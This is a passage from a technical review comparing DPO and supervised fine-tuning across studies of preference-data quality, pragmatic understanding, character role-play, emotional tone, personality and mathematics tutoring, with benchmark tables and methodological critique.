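Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude instead that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model as Geng's team and used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into "best", "high", "medium", "low" and "worst". They then trained the model with DPO on different combinations, and also ran SFT on the best responses. The table shows results for UltraFeedback prompts. The last column averages the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate with scores for mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following.

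| Training after the original SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 62.0 |
| DPO, high over worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |
| SFT on the best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 |

Improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while worsening the rejected response from "high" to "worst" added 2.9. But improving the chosen response also widens the contrast if the rejected response stays the same, so Pan and colleagues ran another experiment to separate the two effects. When they held the difference in reward at about 3.5, raising the quality of the chosen responses by 2.2 added 8.7 points. When they held the chosen responses fixed, widening the difference from 1.9 to 3.5 added only 1.4 points. Relative to the size of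 each change, improving the chosen responses helped several times as much as widening the difference.

They also show mathematically that one form of DPO is close to SFT. In this form, the chosen responses are fixed and the model being trained generates the rejected ones during training. For responses that a model samples from itself, the SFT gradient averages to zero, because raising the probability of some responses lowers that of others. If β is small, the DPO weight stays near 0.5 and the rejected response's part of the DPO gradient almost disappears. DPO then amounts to SFT on the chosen responses with a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the experiment on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for SFT.

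### How far the two findings agree

Some of the disagreement depends on the benchmark. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the chosen response had nearly four times as much effect as the rejected one on AlpacaEval 2, but about twice as much on the average of all five benchmarks (4.4 points compared with 2.3). The Olmo 3 results fit this pattern. Adding weak responses and rejecting the worst ones raised the overall average by two points but left the AlpacaEval 2 score almost unchanged, moving it from 47.5% to 47.0%.

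The two teams also agree that a wider contrast eventually stops helping. Geng and colleagues found a plateau, and Pan and colleagues argue that DPO needs a certain amount of contrast but gains little from more. Their pairs may already have exceeded that amount.

A formula proved by Pan and colleagues helps to explain how weak pairs can work. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

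π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x)]^(1/β)

where π_chosen and π_rejected give the frequency of each response among the chosen and the rejected ones. Suppose that a model makes a certain mistake in 10% of its responses, and that the mistake appears in 30% of the chosen responses and 60% of the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen responses would teach the model to make the mistake 30% of the time. DPO with β = 1 would halve the weight of responses with the mistake and multiply the weight of the others by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. The model would then make the mistake about 3% of the time, less often than either source of training data.

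Pan and colleagues nevertheless call it "intuitively unreasonable" to expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses. Their formula allows this, and the mathematics results show that it can happen, since the student outperformed both teachers. They also prove that DPO does not change the probability of a response that appears in no training pair, but the proof treats each response separately, and real models do not. In the headings experiment, responses with 80 headings became typical even though no training pair contained one.

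The contrast matters less when the chosen responses are good, because SFT can then produce much of the improvement. In the UltraFeedback experiment, SFT on the best responses achieved almost all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and about 70% of its gain on the five-benchmark average. With weak chosen responses, SFT made models worse in every test by Geng's team, while DPO usually helped. But in a second experiment by Pan and colleagues, on a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant, DPO with "low" responses over "worst" ones reduced the five-benchmark average from 54.5 to 53.5.

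The teams still disagree about whether the chosen responses need to be better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues found that improving them beyond that level brought little gain, whereas Pan and colleagues found that AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising up to the best responses available. Yet their best scores on that test were almost the same. Geng's team reached 36.1% with a 3-billion-parameter model's responses, and Pan's reached 36.5% with the best of five responses, though Geng's team reported the best of five runs and Pan's averaged three. Geng's team also used at least 100,000 pairs, compared with about 42,000 for Pan's, so the larger number of pairs may have made up for their lower quality.

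## Which method better teaches a model to respond to implied meaning?

Pragmatics is the study of how context shapes what people mean by their words. "It's chilly in here" describes the temperature, but a guest who says it beside an open window is probably asking someone to close it. A model that replies with the usual temperature of a living room has missed the request, even though it understood the sentence. Wu and colleagues found that DPO taught models to handle such cases better than SFT, and they used this result to argue for training on preferences rather than gold answers. But in a later experiment, where the gold answers explained their reasoning, SFT matched DPO in one of three models and outperformed it in another.

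### DPO against SFT on social questions

Wu and colleagues used four collections of multiple-choice questions.

| Dataset | Subject | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-IQA | Everyday social situations | 33,410 | 2,224 |
| PUB | Implied meaning, presupposition, words that depend on context | 18,627 | – |
| PragMega | Polite deceit, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humour | – | 130 |
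| Ludwig | Implied meaning | – | 718 |

They started from three chat models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion. They trained each model with SFT or DPO on either Social-IQA or PUB, using one pass through the data and the same learning rate. They therefore tested DPO as an alternative to SFT for further training chat models.

In the main test, the models answered in their own words, and GPT-4 scored each answer and the gold answer from 1 to 10. The final score also takes account of length:

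score = (total for the model's answers / total for the gold answers) × σ((average gold length − average model length) / τ)

Here τ sets how strongly length counts. The second factor is 0.5 when the lengths are equal, and it falls as the model's answers get longer. DPO models beat SFT models in almost every combination of model, training data and test. Length is unlikely to explain this, because the DPO models tended to give long answers, which the formula penalises.

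The 12 volunteers who ranked the answers agreed with GPT-4 about which method was better. The table gives their average scores, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Starting model | Original model | After SFT | After DPO | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.75 | 2.11 | 2.81 | 2.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.44 | 2.05 | 2.81 | 2.72 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.33 | 2.19 | 2.66 | 2.83 |

Only one person judged each of the 192 questions, which would be 64 per model if they were split evenly. If the answers to 64 questions were ranked at random, two sources would differ by more than about 0.45 only one time in twenty. DPO's lead over SFT is larger than that for all three models (0.70, 0.76 and 0.47), but its lead over the original model is smaller for all three (0.06, 0.37 and 0.33). SFT made the smaller Llama model's answers worse, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the methods for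 that model.

DPO's advantage carried over to datasets the models had not trained on. The larger Llama model did better on Social-IQA after DPO on PUB than after DPO on Social-IQA itself. There were two exceptions. Pythia scored slightly lower on Ludwig after DPO on PUB than after SFT on the same data. On the multiple-choice version of PragMega, the larger Llama model did worse with DPO than with SFT, although people ranked its free-form answers highest.

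### Effects on other abilities

Wu and colleagues also ran six general benchmarks, covering examination questions, science, mathematics and reading, on every trained model. Across three models and two training sets, this gave 36 comparisons between the methods, and DPO scored higher in 35. DPO models scored above their starting models in 34 cases, while SFT models scored below theirs in 27. The SFT losses were modest, although Wu and colleagues describe SFT as far worse at preserving these abilities. The largest loss was 3 points, when the smaller Llama model's mathematics score fell from 23.2% to 20.2%.

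DPO's largest gains over the starting models came on multiple-choice science questions. DPO had trained the models to rank one option above the others, so some of this gain may come from practice with that format. That practice can't explain the mathematics results, where the models had to work out an answer. On those questions, DPO models did little better than the starting models, while SFT models did worse.

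Wu and colleagues also used DPO to train only some layers of the smaller Llama model, which processes text in 32 successive layers. Freezing the first four or eight layers did not hurt performance. Freezing roughly the first half removed much of the benefit, and training only the layers after the 21st gave almost none. Wu and colleagues compare this to the role of high-level thinking in human social reasoning. A simpler explanation is that freezing more layers left fewer parameters to train. They did not train the early layers alone or repeat the test with SFT, so the results don't show where in the model pragmatic ability lies.

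### An image-guessing game

In another test, LLaVA 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images, had to describe a picture so that a listener could pick it out from a set. The listener was CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The task requires some theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows or believes, because a good description depends on what the listener needs to be told.

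Each training picture came with five captions. Wu and colleagues used the caption that CLIP scored as the best match as the chosen response, and one of the other four, picked at random, as the rejected response. CLIP scored the DPO model's captions higher than the SFT model's in 58.8% of comparisons and higher than the original model's in 54.6%. The SFT model's captions scored higher than the original model's in only 43.4%.

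In the game itself, the differences almost disappeared. The listener's first guess was right 31.0% of the time with the original speaker, 30.5% after SFT and 31.9% after DPO. Both the training preferences and the evaluation results came from CLIP models, so DPO may have learned what works for CLIP more than what a human listener would need.

### What the gold answers taught

Wu and colleagues blame SFT's poor results on its reliance on one fixed answer, but another possible explanation is the style of their gold answers. These came from multiple-choice tests, where they were written to be selected, and many would make poor replies. For a question about how Austin would feel after a bad sunburn, the gold answer is "Burned." For one about what Riley will do next after dodging questions about crimes, it is "Lie more." SFT on thousands of such answers teaches a model to reply in the same style.

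For the smaller Llama model, people ranked the gold answers well below the model's existing answers (2.34 against 2.75). Training it to imitate the gold answers should therefore make its answers worse, as SFT on weaker models' responses did in experiments by Geng's team. DPO only requires the gold answer to be better than the alternatives. Pythia's answer after DPO was that Austin would be sad that he couldn't go out in the sun again, and GPT-4 scored this above the gold answer.

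This explanation fits the other two models less well, because people ranked the gold answers above the models' original output, yet SFT still lowered their scores. The models may have learned to write answers as short as the options without learning to infer the implied meaning. A short answer has to be exactly right to work, because it contains no explanation to make up for a small error.

The opposite fault appeared after DPO. One test question sets up a joke about a woman who wants her ashes scattered at the local mall. The gold punchline is that her daughter will then visit twice a week. The larger Llama model rambled about how much time the woman had spent there and the smell in the food court. GPT-4 gave the model's response 4 points and the gold punchline 9.

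If terse gold answers were the problem, SFT should do much better with fuller ones.

### Adding written reasoning

Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Understand the Implication*. Their models had to decide whether an indirect answer means yes or no. For example, answering "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?" means yes. In one version of the training data, the gold response was only the label. In the other, it was an explanation written by GPT-4o mini, followed by the label. DPO paired the same gold responses with rejected ones that gave the wrong label, preceded in the second version by a faulty explanation.

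Each of three small models was trained separately with SFT and with DPO, so DPO again replaced SFT. The table shows the average F1 score, out of 100, on three test sets. F1 combines the share of the model's yes and no answers that are right with the share of the true ones it finds.

| Model | Before training | SFT, label only | DPO, label only | SFT with reasoning | DPO with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
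| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 67.9 | 82.3 | 81.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 | 78.4 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 88.5 | 93.3 | 84.2 |

Four of these published averages differ by about 0.7 from the mean of the three test scores, but correcting them would not change the ranking of the methods for any model.

With labels alone, DPO won every time, as it had for Wu's team. The rejected label gave DPO no extra information, because a "yes" already rules out "no". The advantage must therefore come from the loss or from how well the training settings suited each method. Sravanthi and colleagues used one learning rate for everything, and Llama did worse after SFT than before it, which suggests that either that rate or the format suited SFT badly. In a smaller run, Gemma scored only 20.2 after SFT on labels, largely because its output was hard to read. A model can therefore score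 low even if it understood the question.

Adding explanations raised the SFT scores by 37.5, 7.0 and 11.1 points, while the DPO scores changed by +13.9, +1.3 and −4.3 points. This supports the view that SFT performs worse when the gold response contains too little to learn from.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to DPO, however. GPT-4o mini kept producing arguments for the correct label even when asked to defend the wrong one, so a linguist wrote 50 templates of faulty reasoning for the rejected explanations. A model could learn to recognise the templates without learning what was wrong with the reasoning. The task also has a correct answer, unlike most of the situations for which Wu's team recommend DPO.

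The explanations helped on other tasks too. Sravanthi and colleagues tested Gemma on presupposition and reference, two tasks it had not been trained on. With labels alone, the average F1 score across the two tasks was 11.7 after SFT and 24.4 after DPO. With explanations, it was 56.8 after SFT and 57.2 after DPO. On figurative language, SFT with explanations scored 62.3, DPO with explanations 58.8 and the untrained model 59.0.

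The content of the explanations mattered, not just their length. When the researchers replaced the good reasoning with faulty reasoning, SFT scores fell as low as 2, far below chance, evidently because the model had learned to follow the bad arguments. DPO scores fell by about 25% to 30% when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected explanations.

### Putting the comparison in the gold response

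Both methods have worked less well with newer models that reason before they answer. In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted them to two Qwen3 models. For Wu's method, they ran DPO on Social-IQA, training only some of the layers, and added reasoning that the model had written after seeing the correct answer. For Sravanthi's, they used SFT with explanations written by GPT-4o mini. The table gives accuracy, with the researchers' own method listed below the others.

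| Training | PragMega, 8B model | PragMega, 14B model | Ludwig, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| DPO, after Wu | 67.5% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| SFT, after Sravanthi | 69.8% | 81.1% | 83.2% |
| SFT on comparisons | 77.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| SFT on comparisons, then reinforcement learning | 80.5% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| People | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.2% |

DPO and the older form of SFT used different data, so the table cannot show which objective is better. The PragMega figures also have standard errors of about 3 points, so some of the drops are uncertain. But DPO's improvement over the original model, already slight for Llama 2 7B, was not repeated on PragMega.

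Park and colleagues' own method puts a comparison into the gold response itself. The model writes questions about implied meaning, then answers them using a special prompt to consider what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. In the chilly room example, it might reason that a comfortable guest would have had no reason to mention the cold. The same model checks the answers, and SFT uses those that pass, with the special prompt removed. This produced 2,759 training examples for the larger model. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards correct answers.

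SFT can therefore teach a model to weigh alternatives if the gold responses do so explicitly. The contribution of the comparisons themselves is less certain. When the prompt asked only for general reasoning about context, the larger model scored 83.4% on PragMega after SFT, against 85.2% with comparisons, a difference well within the margin of error. Both versions beat the untrained model.

Reinforcement learning also did better than SFT in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), which tested theory of mind. It led by an average of 6.0% on stories and 2.1% on conversations. Since reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts, this result is evidence about the limits of SFT, not about DPO.

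### Pragmatic ability at each stage of training

Results from the largest survey of models favour the DPO stage, but they cannot isolate the effect of the DPO objective. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*. Eighteen of these were six models, each tested after initial training, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO. Each question gave two replies with similar literal meaning but different tone. For example, a colleague asked "Are you going to the gym?" might admit to having slacked off lately or say "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain what the speaker intended and why they might choose one reply over the other.

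With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the DPO version's explanations beat the SFT version's for all six models, winning 55.3% to 92.3% of comparisons. The SFT version beat the first-stage model in five cases, winning 61.3% to 73.7% of comparisons. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose SFT version won only 43.2%. This model also gained the most from DPO.

DPO followed SFT in every case and used different data, so the gains could come from the extra data, the contrast between responses or the further training. The gains show that a general preference stage can improve a model's explanations of implied meaning, but not that DPO would do better than SFT on the same material. All six models also received their later training from the same organisation, the Allen Institute for AI, with similar data. In the test, models analyse someone else's remark, which is a different skill from noticing a hint and acting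 on it.

Models have some pragmatic ability before supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation. Yu and colleagues found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored around 6 out of 10 after initial training alone. On an older test of indirect yes-or-no answers, OLMo 2 32B reached 75.5% at that stage, compared with 57.7% for the much larger GPT-3. Fine-tuning may therefore work partly by drawing out an ability the model already has.

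### Prompting without further training

Results from prompting support the same conclusion. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) added a short summary of a linguistic theory to the prompt and asked models to reason with it. One summary described the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative, so if a remark seems false, irrelevant or obscure, they look for a meaning that would make it cooperative.

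On 520 PragMega questions, prompting with a summary of Grice's theory raised every tested model's accuracy by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts. Accuracy improved most on irony. GPT-4o did better than people without any change to its parameters. Summaries of unrelated theories, such as graph theory, and of theories the researchers invented never did as well as the better of the two relevant summaries.

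Merely naming a real theory raised larger models' scores by 1 to 3 points. The theory itself may have had little to do with this, because naming an invented one, in which meaning depends on the distance between speaker and listener, often worked better.

Prompting can improve replies as well as test answers. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, studied messages such as "I don't know how to start this assignment", a statement that implies a request for help. People rated the model's responses as more relevant and of higher quality when the prompt directed the model to the implied intention. In a follow-up, new participants who compared selected pairs side by side also chose these responses more often.

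Neither prompting study included SFT or DPO. Wu's and Sravanthi's teams did not test whether a prompt of this kind could match their training, so prompting alone might produce some of the gains they report.

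## Which method better teaches character, tone and teaching style?

DPO has usually improved a model's character or teaching style when applied after SFT. When researchers used it instead of SFT to give a model an emotional tone, it did worse than SFT, although the two methods used different training data. There is no single correct character or tone, so the results also depend on how researchers defined success in each experiment.

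### A character at different points in a story

If a former bully asked Harry Potter for help ten years later, the Harry of the first book would probably refuse, while the Harry of the fifth would be more willing to forgive. Both answers are in character, but each fits only one part of the story.

In *ARCANE*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 19 novels into a test of this distinction. The models described how each main character changes along particular dimensions, such as Harry's move from punishing wrongdoers to forgiving them, and divided each change into phases. Each test item poses the same situation at every phase and has a reference response for each phase. The situation may be a scene from the book, a new event in the book's world or an event in another era.

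The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on 12 of the novels. They began with SFT on responses that GPT-5.4 mini wrote with access to the reference responses. They then ran DPO on 14,671 preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen response fits the character's current phase, and the rejected response fits the same character in a neighbouring phase. Both answer the same question, so they differ mainly in which phase they fit.

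The main tests used five other novels. For the scores below, the prompt described the character's development up to the chapter in question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge, gave scores out of 100 on four criteria:

- whether the action fits the phase
- whether the reasoning fits the phase
- whether the reference reasoning would lead to that action
- whether the responses change in the right way from phase to phase.

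These are the average scores of the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage of training:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0 |
| SFT | 57.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.2 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 68.2 |

SFT raised the score by 7.3 points and DPO by a further 2.9. In an item-by-item comparison, the DPO model scored higher than the SFT model on 940 of 1,750 items and lower on 702, with an average gain of 1.89 points. The comparison did not include a model with a second round of SFT, so some of this gain may come from the extra training. More SFT on the chosen responses lowered scores in the contrast experiments by Geng's team, but those experiments measured general ability, not role-play.

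DPO's effect also varied with the kind of situation. The next table averages the four criteria over all five test novels. The scores by training stage cover only four of those novels, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

| Situation | 8B, SFT | 8B, SFT then DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene from the book | 53.5 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 55.4 |
| New event in the book's world | 51.6 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 61.9 |
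| Event in another era | 52.0 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 63.8 |

The larger model gained almost 5 points on both kinds of new situation but lost nearly 4 on scenes from the book. Song and colleagues suggest that the loss came from training the model to separate neighbouring phases where their responses should overlap. Characters often have little choice in a scene from the book, whatever the phase. In 68.5% of the book-scene items, at least two neighbouring phases had reference responses that were hard to tell apart, compared with 22.8% of the items set in another era. But the smaller model learned from the same pairs and improved on book scenes, so overlap cannot fully explain the loss.

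For the larger model, DPO's advantage also depended on the prompt. The researchers tried five other prompts, including one with only the character's name and the chapter, and others with chapter summaries or passages from the book. With all five, the larger DPO model scored 0.4 to 3.1 points below the SFT model. The smaller DPO model beat the smaller SFT model with every prompt. DPO seems mainly to have taught the larger model to use the description of the character's development. When the researchers replaced that description with another character's, the larger DPO model did worse than with no description.

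### What Don Quixote's phases have in common

Don Quixote spends most of the novel acting as a knight and repents near the end. The SFT model gave him the same knightly manner in every phase, with lines such as "Stand aside, good people, I go in service of order". After DPO, the repentant Don Quixote dropped this manner and asked his family to "settle what ought to be settled in peace".

The difference between the two losses may explain this. Don Quixote's gold responses have a chivalrous manner in every phase, so every SFT example reinforces it, while only the examples from the last phase teach repentance. In DPO, both responses in a preference pair have the chivalrous manner, so its effects on the gradient largely cancel out, leaving the difference between the responses, in this case the turn towards family.

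SFT could still learn the distinction, because its gold responses differ between phases and the prompt describes the phase. Song and colleagues suggest that the pairs may have an advantage because they make a small difference a larger part of the training signal, but they did not test this explanation separately.

A language model also examined 180 items on which the SFT and DPO models differed. The DPO model's characters typically changed more between phases. Its Voldemort, for example, showed signs of losing his composure, while the SFT version stayed stoical throughout. Hagrid was an exception, because his expansive talk suited scenes with several speakers better than the first-person inner monologue that the trained model had learned to write.

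The judge might also have simply preferred the first-person style to the untrained model's third-person narration. To test this, Song and colleagues told the untrained 32-billion-parameter model to answer in the first person. Its score on 150 items fell from 53.8 to 50.0, while the DPO model scored 56.7, so style alone does not explain the gain over the untrained model.

With a one-paragraph instruction, the untrained model's responses differed substantially between phases on 62.2% of items, up from 10.5% without it and close to the DPO model's 65.3%. But the prompted model's responses were less accurate than the DPO model's. It added names and events where they did not belong, such as Voldemort in a city transport hub.

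All these scores depend on one reading of each character. Three people checked the judge's verdicts on 70 items, and a majority found 61 of the verdicts reasonable. The only blind check of the reference responses covered 15 items about Ron Weasley. The readers found all 15 defensible, which is encouraging but is only weak evidence about the other characters.

### Reinforcement learning with a rubric

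The last stage of training started from the DPO model. The model generated eight responses to each prompt, and another language model, Qwen3.6 27B, scored them against the reference response. These scores were the reward. The rubric covered the first three criteria, which apply to one phase at a time.

This stage raised the average score from 60.2 to 68.2 and made up for what DPO had lost on scenes from the book. A graded score can reward the same behaviour in two phases if it suits both, whereas a preference pair always favours one response even when both are acceptable.

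The average score on the three rewarded criteria rose by 8.8 to 9.3 points with each of three judges. The fourth criterion, change from phase to phase, was not rewarded. Its score rose by 5.7 points with the main judge but fell by 5.0 and 5.8 with the other two. Individual responses therefore fitted their phases better, but it is unclear whether the character developed more convincingly over the whole story. Song and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning directly after SFT, so their results do not show whether the DPO stage was necessary.

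### Emotional tone

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, trained chat models to express emotions such as joy, anger and guilt. They applied SFT and DPO separately to the same starting model, and also tried prompting. The models described their feelings, invented memories and completed ambiguous stories, and GPT-4o identified the emotion in each text. In a separate multiple-choice test, the researchers asked the models which emotion they were feeling. The table gives the main results for Llama 3.1 8B.

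| Method | Intended emotion in open writing | Intended emotion in multiple choice | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with instructions | 77.5% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.3 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 3.8 |

SFT did better than DPO on every measure, but the comparison is not a fair test of the two losses. The SFT model trained for 2,048 steps on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, while the DPO model trained for 128 steps on emotion-labelled texts by internet users. DPO might have done better with the rewritten sentences, since each came with a neutral version that could have served as the rejected response.

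However, more training did not solve DPO's problems. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that DPO's effect on emotion changed unpredictably as training continued, and that the writing got worse. SFT strengthened the emotion more smoothly and kept the text fluent. Three other models showed the same general pattern.

Anger and joy are also easier to recognise than a character's gradual change of heart. An angry sentence shows what the model should imitate, so SFT may be able to learn from it without a contrasting example. Prompting worked even better, which suggests that the chat model could already express these emotions and needed only a clear request.

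### Personality and the choice of test

The same study trained models to be more or less extraverted. SFT and DPO both did well on a personality questionnaire, but less well when the models responded to everyday situations or a classifier judged personality from their writing style. A model can learn to agree that it enjoys parties without becoming more outgoing in conversation.

In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) object to another common practice, testing one trait at a time. Psychologists often describe personality with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. If each trait is either high or low, there are 32 possible profiles. Guessing gets a single trait right half the time but a whole profile only 3.1% of the time.

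Rajput's team trained models on about 2,100 personal essays by people with known profiles, using SFT, DPO and ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term. They don't specify whether DPO started from the SFT model or replaced SFT. They then asked each model to take on all 32 profiles in turn, writing an essay and answering a questionnaire for each.

No method worked on the four open models trained on the essays. In total, the models reproduced 6 of 128 profiles with SFT, 3 with DPO and 5 with ORPO. They also reproduced 6 before this training, and guessing would give about 4. These numbers are too small to rank the methods. Neither adding part of the questionnaire to the training data nor starting from versions of the models without safety training made much difference.

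Rajput and colleagues conclude that success on single traits can hide failure on the whole personality, but their test is strict. If errors were independent, a model that got each trait right 80% of the time would reproduce the whole profile only 33% of the time, and a model with 60% accuracy per trait would do so only 8% of the time. A model can therefore do poorly on whole profiles even if it has learned something about individual traits.

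The pairs may also have suited DPO badly. For each chosen essay, the researchers picked rejected essays at random from people with different profiles. One essay might describe a football game and the other a quarrel with a flatmate, so most of the differences between them would be unrelated to personality. Song's team avoided this problem by keeping the character, situation and question the same within each pair.

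After SFT, every model tested varied less in its questionnaire answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the variance fell from 1.86 to 1.40 with one form of the questionnaire. The published figures don't cover DPO. Lower variance makes the test more reliable, but it doesn't show that training achieved its aim, because a model can give steady answers and still have the wrong personality.

### DPO first, then SFT on the model's own words

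Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, reversed the usual order of the two methods. They wanted to change an assistant's ordinary manner without telling it in each conversation to play a part. They wrote constitutions for 11 personas, including humorous, sarcastic, loving and sycophantic ones. Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements, such as one expressing a willingness to tease gently. They trained three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt each persona.

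In the DPO stage, a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and produced the chosen responses by answering a set of prompts in character. The model being trained produced the rejected responses by answering the same prompts without the constitution. The loss also included a small SFT term on the chosen responses, so this stage was not purely DPO.

The resulting model then produced 12,000 texts for SFT. In 10,000 of them, it responded to prompts about itself, such as a request for a biography describing its character and values. The other 2,000 were ten-turn conversations in which the model played both sides. Maiya and colleagues hoped these texts would add character details that were not in the constitution.

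To test how firmly the models held their personas, the researchers told them to drop any role-play and answer naturally, then used a classifier to identify the persona from each response. Models with both stages of training stayed in character more reliably on average than those with DPO alone. Both groups did so more reliably on average than models given a persona through prompting or activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes.

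In a second test, the original chat model answered a user's first message in its usual manner, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognised the intended persona, as an F1 score from 0 to 1. The last column comes from a separate comparison and shows how often a model judge rated the responses of the model trained with both stages as more coherent than those of the DPO-only model.

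| Model | F1 after DPO | F1 after DPO, then SFT | More coherent with both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 77.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 87.9% |

This comparison shows that SFT on self-generated text adds to the effect of DPO, but it does not show whether DPO was necessary, because no model was trained with SFT alone. The SFT stage also gave the models both more training and practice in longer conversations. Either could have helped them stay in character after an out-of-character first reply.

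In experiments on general chat by Wang's team, however, a round of SFT after DPO undid much of DPO's gain. One difference is that Wang's team used an ordinary dataset of conversations for SFT, whereas Maiya's team used text written by the DPO model itself, which already expressed the new persona. SFT after DPO may therefore be safer when the DPO model writes the gold responses.

DPO alone can also leave tendencies that an opposing instruction does not fully remove. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to make chat models favour either logic or feeling, then tested them on tasks such as choosing between gambling machines. Without this training, Llama 3.2 3B chose the machine with fewer previous results 74.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% after training to favour feeling. An instruction to be logical raised these figures to 78.6% and 66.3%, which closed most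 of the gap but not all of it. The experiment compared DPO with prompting, not with SFT.

### A mathematics tutor

A good tutor gives the pupil a useful hint without giving away the answer. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this, using conversations about school mathematics problems between human tutors and pupils played by GPT-3.5.

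The experiment had two SFT baselines. One model imitated the human tutors, and the other imitated GPT-4o, which had instructions on good teaching. DPO started from the model that had imitated GPT-4o.

To make the preference pairs, the researchers collected possible tutor replies from the human tutors, GPT-4o and two small Llama models. They scored each reply with the formula

score = λ × predicted chance of a correct answer + (1 − λ) × teaching quality

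A separate model predicted whether the pupil would answer the tutor's next question correctly. GPT-4o rated teaching quality, including whether the tutor identified the mistake, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the pupil. Each reply's score weighted these two parts equally (λ = 0.5). Two replies formed a pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1, and the higher-scoring reply was the chosen response.

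| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Teaching quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 43% | 7.20 |
| Llama, SFT on human tutors | 47% | 4.73 |
| Llama, SFT on GPT-4o's replies | 47% | 8.93 |
| Llama, SFT on GPT-4o's replies, then DPO | 65% | 9.37 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.40 |

For teaching quality, the choice of responses used for SFT mattered far more than DPO. SFT on GPT-4o's replies scored 4.2 points higher than SFT on the human tutors' replies, and DPO added only another 0.44 points. Many of the human tutors' replies were short and only told the pupil to try again, so SFT on them reproduced those weaknesses.

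DPO made a larger difference to the predicted chance of a correct answer, raising it by 18 percentage points. But its training pairs reflected the predictions about pupils, which gave it information that the SFT models lacked. SFT on only the highest-scoring replies would have been a closer comparison. The same prediction model helped choose the training pairs and measured the result, so the DPO model may have learned to score well on its predictions without helping pupils as much as the figures suggest.

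One problem in the test set shows how this could happen. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and a pupil has forgotten to subtract the cost. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked the pupil to recalculate the total. The DPO model asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" The predicted chance of the pupil answering correctly was 59% after GPT-4o's reply and 84% after the DPO model's.

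The smaller step may be good teaching for a pupil who is stuck. But a tutor can raise the chance of a correct answer just by asking easier questions, and a pupil who correctly answers "What is 50 divided by 2?" may still not understand profit. Scarlatos and colleagues included the teaching-quality score partly to discourage oversimplified replies. They acknowledge that only a trial with real pupils could show whether the method improves learning.

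Two university students rated 50 tutor turns without knowing which tutor had written them. They gave the DPO model an average of 8.55 for teaching quality, compared with 8.07 for GPT-4o and 7.36 for the human tutors. They also ranked its replies as the most likely to lead to a correct answer. The students agreed very little, with correlations of 0.15 for the quality ratings and 0.06 for the rankings. They did not see replies from either SFT model, so the only evidence that DPO improved on SFT comes from the automatic scores.

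## When is supervised fine-tuning enough?

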